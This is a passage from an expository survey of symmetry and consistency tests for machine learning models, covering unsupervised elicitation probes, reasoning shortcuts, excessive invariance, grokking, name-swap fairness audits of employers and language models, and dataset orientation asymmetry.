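These theorems show that wrong probes with a perfect loss exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including some on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods separated positive film reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Contrast-consistent search also made much the same predictions as a standard method that finds the direction of greatest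 variation without a consistency condition, so the condition seems to have contributed little.

Later work had more success with consistency. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training data. Their algorithm looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and repairs simple contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both being marked correct. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct ones for school maths and for questions about common misconceptions. But the method did no better than guessing when the researchers ranked poems by whether they mentioned the sun, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. The paper also reports that five human annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written, and their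 labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests a range of such methods on data with a competing feature. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on maths problems when the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, but less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation. The researchers also asked for the factual correctness of statements by politicians and other public figures, but nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. These methods seem to find whichever concept is most prominent in the model, which is sometimes the truth, but the consistency condition can't guarantee that.

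### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model can also give correct, symmetric answers while misreading its input. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) studies systems in which a neural network recognises concepts and a fixed set of rules turns them into an answer. Such a driving system might mistake pedestrians for red lights and still correctly predict that the car should stop. A test that compares only the final answers can't detect this kind of error, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

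Xu asked how far the symmetries of a task's rules account for such shortcuts. These symmetries relabel concepts. For example, if a rule requires only that two objects have the same colour, swapping red and blue throughout turns every valid description into another valid one. Two descriptions connected by a symmetry can then count as the same confusion with different labels. Across eleven families of rules, the share of pairs of valid descriptions that no symmetry connects ranged from 0% to 99.9999%, depending on the structure of the rule.

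Xu then trained networks to read pairs of handwritten digits, giving them only the sum or only the product of each pair. Ten networks per task each read 2,000 test pairs. The sum networks never got the right sum from the wrong digits, while the product networks got the right product from the wrong digits 94 times, and the product was zero every time. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so training has almost no way to correct the other one. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 normally does, all 33 cases of a right answer from wrong digits involved 7.

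In 66 of the 94 cases (70%), the misread pair was in the same orbit as the true one, as when a network read 0 × 1 as 0 × 3. In nearly all the other cases, one digit was 0 and the network misread the other, nonzero digit as 0 too. No symmetry of the rule can turn a nonzero digit into 0, because 0 behaves unlike every other digit. So the symmetries accounted for most of the shortcuts but not all. They were also poor predictors of where shortcuts would occur, since twelve other sums and products had similar ambiguities and none of the networks produced a shortcut there. Xu concludes that symmetry analysis can identify possible failures but can't predict which will occur. The experiment is modest evidence about learned shortcuts, because independent misreadings at the networks' ordinary error rates would have produced about two-thirds as many.

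Symmetrisation can't recover the intended concept in these systems. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, prove that averaging over every relabelling that preserves the answer doesn't change the accuracy of the answers, but spreads the model's confidence evenly over the concepts that the rules can't distinguish. Suppose a network assigns a 95% probability to a light being red, but the rules would work equally well with red and green exchanged. The average is 50% for each colour, so it doesn't show which colour the light is. It is still a better estimate of what the training data can establish, and in tests on digits the averaged model was better calibrated than an ensemble of models.

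### Models that ignore changes that matter

A model may pass a symmetry test because it responds to too little of its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, with accuracy close to that of common networks of the time. It converts a photograph into two lists of numbers, only the first of which determines the class it predicts. The researchers combined the first list from one photograph with the second list from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A conventional network had nearly the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding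 some features that predict the class but not for also using the others.

Training a model to be stable can make this worse. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, and a common defence is to train a classifier to keep its answer when every pixel changes by up to a fixed amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a digit classifier that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

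But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The researchers made such changes with a program and by hand, and human readers saw a new digit in 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier agreed with the readers on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones, which is about what one would expect if it always kept its old answer. Its guarantee was for a symmetry that the task doesn't have. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

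Recent language models behave similarly to those older image classifiers. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, edited logic puzzles by changing words such as "left" to "right", and used a solver to find edits that left the correct answer unchanged. These edits barely changed accuracy. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 84.3% on one set of puzzles before the edits and 84.7% after up to four of them. Some individual answers did change, but about as many became correct as became wrong. A model would also have kept its accuracy if the edits had no effect on its answers. The researchers therefore made other edits that changed the correct answer, and several models kept giving the old one.

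*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a starker case in language models edited to insert a new fact. One edit made a model name English as the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. The edited model also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The model might still have appeared consistent on a test that only reworded the sentence without "not".

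Good performance on reworded questions is also weak evidence of how a model will handle questions that have no answer. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the stronger models handled changes that preserved a question's meaning well. But every model did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of pointing out the flaw.

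### What happens when developers train a model to pass

Once developers can measure a violation, they can also train a model to reduce it. They can add transformed copies of the data, symmetrise the outputs, or add a consistency loss, which penalises differences between outputs that should match:

total loss = task loss + λ × symmetry violation

The number λ is the weight given to the violation. All three methods reduce the violation directly, whether or not they remove the fault that caused it.

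In the watermark example, a consistency loss can reach zero if the classifier ignores the logo or if it responds to the logo equally in both corners. The task loss favours the second, because the logo predicts the label well in the training data. Data augmentation has the same weakness. It puts the logo on the right as often as on the left, and a classifier that responds to it equally in both corners fits all the copies. After either kind of training, a perfect score on the flip test gives almost no information about whether the classifier still uses the logo.

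Some results described earlier follow this pattern. Averaging over orientations made the predicted spectrum of tetrafluoroaniline symmetric but no more accurate, and prompting GPT-4 to respect negation showed no sign of improving its performance on the other checks. In both cases, someone who tested only the symmetry being corrected would have overestimated the model's improvement.

Training on a true symmetry can still be worthwhile because it gives the model correct information about the task. Averaging the model's outputs over an orbit also never increases the average squared error on that orbit. In some tasks, training on the symmetry can lead the model to the right rule.

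### The grokking threshold

The best evidence that a low violation can indicate a correct model comes from Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Most of their networks were transformers with a single layer. Each learned one of 14 tasks from part of the possible examples:

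- Six tasks were in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Here the limit was 113, and the network trained on 30% of the pairs.
- Six tasks asked for the shortest distance between two points in a network such as a ring or a grid. Training used 80% of the pairs.
- Two tasks asked which of two people was older, taller or heavier. Training used 20% of the examples.

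For arithmetic, Hwang and Park tested commutativity, x + y = y + x, and associativity, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), with suitable substitutes for operations such as subtraction. For distances, they used the rule that if b lies on a shortest path from a to c, the distances from a to b and from b to c must add up to the distance from a to c. For comparisons, they used transitivity. They call all these symmetries, though the last two are metamorphic relations that link several answers. They measured violations by the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities that should match, averaged over both directions for arithmetic and comparisons.

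They trained 20 networks per task from different random starting points. The networks first reached perfect accuracy on the training data without doing well on new examples. Violations then fell while the training loss stayed near zero, and accuracy on new examples rose. Each task had a characteristic level of violation that separated the networks with perfect test accuracy from the others, although the boundary wasn't fully sharp. The largest violation on any single example separated them similarly.

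Hwang and Park also trained networks to pass the test by adding the violation to the training loss, the kind of training that fails in the watermark example. Here it consistently shortened the time to perfect test accuracy, and by more than the other methods they tried. In a two-layer network that learned modular addition without weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), it shortened that time by a factor of up to 100. This experiment is stronger evidence than the threshold because it deliberately changed the violation, and the networks learned the correct rule sooner.

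### Why the threshold may not carry over to large models

Half of the threshold result is almost automatic. A network that gives the right answer to every example with high confidence can't violate the relations much. The informative half is that networks with low violations had also learned the rule. That depends on how much these particular relations determine, and associativity determines a great deal. Suppose a network knows what every number plus 1 is. Then it can get 5 + 2 only one way without breaking associativity:

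5 + 2 = 5 + (1 + 1) = (5 + 1) + 1 = 6 + 1 = 7

Repeating this step fixes the whole table, so 113 correct entries determine all 12,769. Transitivity does the same for a list of people if the network correctly compares each person with the next, and the rule for distances works similarly along a path. But a flip connects a photograph only with its own mirror image, so no series of flips leads from a photograph in the training set to a new one.

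Even these relations don't determine the answer without the data. A network that computed x + y + 1 would obey both commutativity and associativity, since either way of combining three numbers gives x + y + z + 2. The training examples rule this network out. They contained no errors and no watermark, so a network that fitted them and obeyed the relations could hardly have learned anything but addition. In the watermark example, by contrast, the faulty classifier fits most of the training data. Large models learn from data with many features like the watermark, and testers usually know only a few of the relations that the right answers obey.

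The threshold would also be hard to use on a new task. It differed from task to task, and Hwang and Park used test accuracy to help locate it, which an overseer without an answer key would not have. They plotted whether each network had generalised by a given point in training, so the threshold is better evidence that low violations and good performance occur together than that one predicts the other. A low violation is informative only once a network has fitted its training data, because an untrained network can also score low.

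Hwang and Park did not test large models. The nearest comparison so far is Hu and colleagues' ranking of six language models on chess, where ranking by consistency largely matched ranking by accuracy. This result is much weaker because it only compares models with one another and doesn't establish how consistent a model must be before it can be trusted. The threshold is most likely to carry over to tasks like arithmetic or sorting, where a few exact relations connect nearly every answer to answers that someone can check.

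## The fairness view that changing a person's group should not change the decision

A swap test for hiring relies on the norm that changing an applicant's group should not change the decision. On this view, a model that gives different answers to two job applications differing only in the name, Emily or Lakisha, is at fault even if it accurately predicts what real employers would decide. The d/2 bound still holds under this norm, but the error is now the distance from the score the applicant should have received, which cannot be determined from records of past decisions.

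### Paired audits of employers

Swap tests for hiring are older than machine learning. In early versions, researchers trained pairs of people, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs in person. But no two people match in every respect an employer might notice, and the applicants knew the study's purpose, which may have changed how they behaved.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided both problems by using fictitious résumés. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each pair, picked at random, carried a distinctively African-American name. Across all 4,870 résumés, those with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those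 with African-American names 6.45% of the time. This difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience.

When the results are counted by employer, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody. Of the remaining 157, 111 favoured the white applicants and 46 the African-American ones. One employer's unequal treatment is weak evidence that names mattered, since the four résumés also differed in content and employers are inconsistent. But if names made no difference, the 157 should have split about evenly, as in the coin-toss test described earlier, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

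A much larger experiment shows that an average can hide discrimination by individual companies. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, usually eight to a job. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an auditor who pooled all the companies would have found no sex discrimination. After adjustment for sampling error, the standard deviation across companies was 2.7 percentage points for the gender gap and 1.9 for the racial gap.

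### What to hold fixed

A tester can run this audit on a machine learning model by giving it the same file twice under two names. But a person's group may also have affected other things in the file, such as where they live or which school they attended, so the tester has to decide whether those should change too.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that they should. On their definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything the group affects changing accordingly. Let A be the group, X the other recorded features, U the background factors that nobody records, and Ŷ the model's prediction. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′,

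P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A←a′ means setting the group to a′ in a causal model, a set of equations describing what affects what. The calculation has three steps: infer the background factors from the person's actual record, change the group, and work out what the rest of the record and the prediction would then have been.

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver's taste for red cars is X = U + 2A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. A group member with X = 5 therefore has U = 3. If the same driver had not been in the group, U would still be 3, but X would be 3 instead of 5.

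An insurer that charges by X alone charges this driver for 5 in the actual world and 3 in the other, which is unfair by the definition, even though the insurer never looks at race. An insurer that charges by X − 2A uses race explicitly but is fair by the definition, because it charges for 3 in both worlds. A plain swap test, which changes A and leaves X at 5, would pass the first insurer, because its price stays the same, and fail the second, because its price rises from 3 to 5.

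A plain swap test and counterfactual fairness can therefore give different results for the same model, depending on the causal equations. The equations were given here, but in practice someone has to assume them, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. Auditors use the plain swap test partly because it needs no causal model, but using it means accepting everything else in the file as a legitimate basis for the decision.

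### Swap tests in language software

In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made swap tests part of a general method for testing language software. One of CheckList's test types, the invariance test, changes something irrelevant in the input and checks that the prediction stays the same. They ran invariance tests on sentiment-rating programs, using tweets about airlines, and counted a failure when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Replacing one person's name with another's caused failures in 2.4% of cases for Microsoft's commercial service, 9.1% for Amazon's and 15.1% for Google's.

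These failures do not necessarily involve a social group, since many of the swaps were like Sharon for Erin. A test on a question-answering model came closer to the fairness question. The model read sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who the doctor was. Each sentence states the right answer, so identifying a wrong one does not require a fairness norm. When the man was not the doctor, the model wrongly chose him 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly chose her 3.2% of the time. The pattern reversed with "secretary", where it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

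The commercial sentiment services also passed a simple fairness check, rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this showed only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Later work on hiring supported their warning.

### Language models that screen résumés

By 2025, several audits had found little racial or gender bias in language models' hiring decisions, at least when the prompt told the models not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites two 2023 studies in which such instructions worked well. It also cites a large 2025 audit by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1 to 2%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the test prompts were too simple.

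The researchers took 111 real IT résumés, varied the name and pronouns to signal a Black or white man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over all four. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were small, under 2 percentage points for race in the four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the company was Meta. The largest gap in the averaged results was 12 points, and some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15.

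Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. For race, this is the reverse of the result of the experiments on employers. The passages about diversity in the description of Meta do not seem to explain the direction, because removing them left the gaps about the same.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only roughly the top 10% of candidates. That test used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The stated reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group.

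Newer models have replaced the commercial models in this study, so the sizes of the gaps are no guide to current systems. The study also omitted detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would supply. Its more lasting result is that the same model can pass a swap test in one setting and fail it in another, so a pass applies only to the kind of prompt the tester used.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by editing the internal activations of the four open models. They ran each model on a separate set of made-up decisions that signalled different groups, and took the difference between the groups' average activations at each layer. After rescaling, this gives a direction u that tracks race or gender. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation v to

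v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v extends along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, the edit sets every activation to 2 along u and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. The paper attributes such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can hardly explain a rise of 13.5 points. Even if race and gender had each made a difference of 12 points, raising everyone to the level of the best-treated group would have increased the overall acceptance rate by only 12 points. The edit probably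 also made this model more likely to accept candidates from every group, which a comparison of groups can't detect.

### Unequal spread in what the résumé leaves out

In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), the economist James Heckman argued that paired audits can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists. He was writing about the older audits with live applicants. In Chicago, employers hired only the white applicant in 9.6% of pairs and only the Black applicant in 4.5%. In Washington, the figures were 19.1% and 5.8%. In Denver, employers more often hired only the Black applicant (8.3% against 4.8%). Heckman pointed out that these differences might depend on how strong the researchers had made the applicants look.

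Suppose an employer hires anyone whose productivity appears to reach a cutoff. Productivity is the sum of what the audit controls, such as qualifications, and what it doesn't, such as reliability. Both groups have the same average on the uncontrolled part, but it varies more in group A, with a standard deviation of 1.5, than in group B, with a standard deviation of 1. Heckman used the same spreads in his illustration. If the uncontrolled part is normally distributed, the hiring rates are:

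| Qualifications | Employer's rule | Group A hired | Group B hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the cutoff | Same cutoff for both | 25% | 16% |
| 1 above the cutoff | Same cutoff for both | 75% | 84% |
| 1 below the cutoff | Cutoff 0.5 higher for group A | 16% | 16% |

In the first row, an applicant needs an unusually good uncontrolled part to reach the cutoff. More members of group A have one, so the audit would show discrimination against group B even though the employer treats both groups alike. In the second row, the employer again treats both groups alike, but only an unusually bad uncontrolled part disqualifies an applicant. More members of group A have one of those too, so the audit would show discrimination against group A. In the last row, the employer does discriminate against group A, but the audit does not detect it.

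Written applications don't remove this problem, because employers may still guess at what a résumé leaves out. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) gives a correction for studies that vary the applicants' qualifications. If what the résumé leaves out varies more in one group, the same improvement in qualifications changes that group's hiring rate less. Researchers can use the size of this difference to work out how unequal the variation is.

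If both applicants' qualifications in the last row of the table increase by 1, group B's hiring rate rises from 16% to 50%, but group A's rises from 16% to only 37%. On the scale of the normal distribution, B moves by 1, from −1 to 0, and A moves by 0.67, from −1 to −0.33. Dividing B's movement by A's gives 1/0.67 = 1.5, the ratio of the two standard deviations. Multiplying A's original −1 by 1.5 gives −1.5, compared with −1 for B. The difference of −0.5 is the employer's penalty against group A, which the raw hiring rates didn't show because both were 16%.

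The correction assumes that a qualification adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups. This would be false if, for example, employers discounted degrees held by Black applicants. Neumark shows that a study with several qualifications can partly check the assumption, since the ratio should be the same for each qualification. The method also assumes a specific distribution, here the normal.

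Bertrand and Mullainathan's data have the variation the method needs. Stronger résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American ones. Neumark notes that a larger spread among Black applicants would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, the measured gap probably understates the discrimination, because a larger spread helps applicants when callback rates are far below 50%, as they were here and are in the table's first row.

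Heckman's objection has less force against a swap test on a model, because the tester controls everything the model receives. If only the name changes and the decision changes by more than the noise floor, the name caused the change. Someone who holds that names should not count will call this a violation whether the model penalises the group or treats it as more variable. But the objection still affects how far a result generalises. A model that treats one group as more variable could favour that group among weak candidates, disfavour it among strong ones and show no gap in between, so a tester should vary the quality of the résumés.

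Karvonen and Marks's results provide a rough test of whether unequal spread alone explains the difference between groups. In the realistic setting, the four open models accepted between 40% and 83% of candidates, and all four favoured Black candidates. If unequal spread were the only cause, the favoured group would change when the acceptance rate crossed 50%, unless the models differed in which group they treated as more varied. A general preference for Black candidates fits these results better.

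### What else a name signals

A name also suggests class and age. Employers who call applicants named Emily more often than applicants named Lakisha might be reacting to how educated they assume the applicants' parents were, and a language model might have learned the same association.

Age is the easier of the two to control. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose both sets of first names from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, so the names suggest roughly the same generation. Kline and colleagues also assigned each applicant a random date of birth. Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back, but because the dates were random, these applicants were split almost evenly between the two sets of names.

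To test whether employers were responding to class rather than race, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each first name's callback rate with the education level of mothers who chose that name, and found little relationship. A better address did not help African-American applicants more than white ones, although it should have if employers were mainly worried that applicants came from poor backgrounds. Kline and colleagues tested whether first names made a difference among applicants of the same race and sex, and could not show that they did.

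These replies make a pure class explanation unlikely, but failing to find an effect of class is weaker evidence than showing that any effect is small. Models can be tested more thoroughly, since a tester can easily run thousands of names and can signal race in other ways. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college also signals prestige and region, but the edit for race, which was derived from different texts, greatly reduced this gap as well. This suggests the models were responding at least largely to race.

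If the principle is that a name should not influence who gets an interview, a model violates it whether it infers race or class from the name. An auditor needs to separate race from class only to claim that the model discriminates by race in particular.

### Whether race can change on its own

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Swap tests seem to assume that race is a separate feature of a person, which could change while everything else stayed the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category, made up of the meanings and relationships that a society attaches to it. These shape where people live, how others see them and what their achievements are taken to show. On this account, it is incoherent to imagine changing only a person's race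 while holding all of that fixed, so no experiment could measure "the effect of race alone". Calling a decision discriminatory also requires a view about what the category means and which ways of acting on it are wrong, and measuring an effect does not provide that view.

Counterfactual fairness is more vulnerable to this objection than a name swap, because its definition refers to the same individual in another group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that anyone who applies the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. Defenders can answer that a causal model makes these choices visible. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that the formal approach makes explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. Critics can then dispute a particular assumption,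 such as whether race affects the choice of college. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and if Kohler-Hausmann is right, some of the arrows in such a model treat parts of the same thing as separate causes and effects.

An audit can rely on a more modest claim. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. Changing the name on a file is well defined, and an auditor can compare the model's outputs before and after. If they differ, the model reacts to a signal of race, which is enough to show that it violates the norm against doing so. The difference doesn't show how the model would have treated the same applicant had they lived a different life.

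The remaining objection is practical. A tester still has to decide which parts of a file count as qualifications and which as signals of race, and the alumni network could be either. A tester who swaps the name but keeps the college accepts any penalty or advantage that the model attaches to the college.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

A model can pass every name swap and still select very different shares of two groups. The demand for equal shares is called demographic parity, and Kusner and colleagues write it as

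P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

Suppose an employer interviews every applicant with at least five years of experience, which includes 60% of one group and 40% of another. The rule doesn't use names, so replacing an applicant's name with one from the other group can't change the decision, but the two groups have different interview rates. If the employer instead interviews the more experienced half of each group, the rates are equal, but the cutoff is six years for the first group and four for the second. An applicant with five years of experience would then be rejected with a name from the first group and interviewed with a name from the second.

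Supporters of the single cutoff can say that it judges each applicant by the same standard, while supporters of separate cutoffs can reply that this standard carries past unfairness forward. Under counterfactual fairness, the answer depends on what caused the difference in experience. Suppose prejudice cost every member of the second group two years of work. An applicant from that group with four years would then have had six as a member of the first group, and only the separate cutoffs treat that person the same in either group.

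In this example, the counterfactually fair rule also produces equal shares. This happens whenever group membership is statistically independent of the background factors, because each person has the same chance in either group and both groups contain the same mix of people. Independence can fail in a real pool of applicants, for instance if the strongest members of one group apply elsewhere. Equal shares also don't guarantee counterfactual fairness. An employer who invited the more experienced half of one group and the less experienced half of the other would invite equal shares, but almost everyone would have been treated differently in the other group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects an earlier paper's claim that the two criteria are basically the same.

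A swap test needs only the model and a set of files, while a test of demographic parity needs data on the people who actually apply. Karvonen and Marks used the same résumés for every group, so their edited models could treat names almost equally and still invite unequal shares of real Black and white applicants.

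## Can an asymmetry be traced to its cause?

People who count every symmetry violation as an error and people who consider most violations harmless can accept the same measurements but disagree about what usually causes violations, and so about whether they are worth investigating. The size of a violation can't establish its cause, but an experiment that changes one suspected cause and holds the rest fixed sometimes can. Researchers have run such experiments on uneven data, the processing of photographs, and the letters that label multiple-choice options.

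### Uneven data

The classifier that Lawrence and colleagues use to measure data asymmetry works as follows for a collection of molecules:

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves, and do the same with the test set.
2. Turn each molecule in one half of each set by a random rotation.
3. Train a small network on the training set to tell the rotated molecules from the untouched ones.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.

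Perfectly even data keep the accuracy near 50%, while the highest possible accuracy depends on the size of the orbit. Take handwritten digits and quarter-turns, which give orbits of four. If every original digit is upright, a random turn still leaves a quarter of the rotated half upright, and no classifier can tell those from originals. They make up an eighth of all the images, so the accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. In general, if an orbit has r versions that occur with probabilities θ₁ to θᵣ,

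best accuracy = 1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ)

With two of the four versions equally common and the others absent, the limit is 75%. For rotations by any angle it is 100%, because a random rotation almost never brings an object back to where it started. Lawrence and colleagues' classifier came very close to the 87.5% limit on handwritten digits, and it did well on most of the 3D datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy |
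|---|---|---|
| QM9 | Small organic molecules | 98.3% |
| MD17, aspirin | Snapshots of a moving molecule | 97.9% |
| MD17, ethanol | Snapshots of a moving molecule | 79.8% |
| OC20 | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3% |
| ModelNet40 | 3D models of 40 kinds of object | 93.9% |

Data asymmetry can begin as a convention for recording structures, as seems to have happened in QM9 and OC20. The software that generated the molecular shapes in QM9 has options that align molecules by default, and the catalyst surfaces in OC20 probably all lie in the same plane.

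A model can learn to depend on orientation even when the correct rule doesn't. Suppose a network has to predict the length of a rod from the positions of its two ends. If every rod in the training data lies along the first axis, the difference between the ends' first coordinates equals the length, and the network can ignore the other coordinates. A network that does this will get every training example right but predict a length of zero for an upright rod. Training on randomly rotated rods would force it to learn the full formula, which is harder and doesn't improve its predictions if the rods it is used on also lie along the first axis.

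Lawrence and colleagues therefore have a second metric, which measures whether orientation helps to predict the label. A small untrained network, equivariant by construction, assigns each object an orientation that turns with the object. A second network predicts the label from that orientation alone. The metric compares the second network's performance with its performance after random rotations have destroyed the information in the orientation. On ModelNet40, orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of about 1.4. On three properties in QM9, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. As a check, the researchers rotated the molecules in another dataset so that the dipole moment, which was the label, always pointed along one axis. The ratio rose from 1.03 to about 3.5.

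### What happens when the data are balanced

Both metrics describe the data, but a model does not necessarily use a cue that the data contains. To find out whether it does, Lawrence and colleagues trained the same architecture on ModelNet40 with and without random rotations.

| Training objects | Accuracy on original test objects | Accuracy on rotated test objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 16.9% |
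| Randomly rotated | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Balancing the orientations closed a gap of 61 points. The figures are averages over three training runs that differed by about a point, so chance in training can't explain the gap. It is hard to trace a cause more clearly than this. But the first network is 16 points better on the original objects. Its reliance on orientation is an advantage for a catalogue in which everything stands upright, but would be a serious fault in a robot that encounters objects lying on their sides.

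On QM9, training on rotated molecules helped or made no clear difference for nearly all 12 properties, even when the test molecules kept their original orientation. The average error in the dipole moment fell from 0.275 to 0.245 debye. This is expected from the second metric, since orientation contains almost no information about these labels. Lawrence and colleagues also suggest that rotation helps a network learn about small pieces of molecules, which already occur in many orientations. Consistent with this, their classifier reached only 65.9% on such pieces. But it did even worse on groups of ten neighbouring points from ModelNet40 (55.6%), where rotation hurt, so learning about small pieces can't be the whole explanation.

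Their theory for linear models describes when removing orientation-dependent features should hurt. Suppose there are n training examples, d features, and d₀ features that don't change under the symmetry, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². With more examples than features, and no penalty on large weights, the expected squared error is

σ²d / (n − d − 1) with all the features, and σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) with only the invariant ones.

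With 101 examples and 50 features, 10 of them invariant, removing the orientation-dependent features cuts the error from σ² to 0.11σ², and in this setting removal always helps. Removal can hurt when there are more features than examples, which is closer to the situation of a large neural network. If a few strong patterns tie the invariant features to the orientation-dependent ones, removal makes the model's predictions vary more from one training sample to the next.

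The classifier can also miss an asymmetry. In one artificial dataset, points lie on two interleaved spirals, each at its own height, and the symmetry is that moving a point to the other height does not change its class. Each point occurs at only one height, so the data are highly asymmetric, yet the classifier scored about 50%. Detecting that a point was at the wrong height required identifying its spiral, which was the original task. The second metric detected this asymmetry. A score near 50% therefore shows only that a small network failed to detect an asymmetry.

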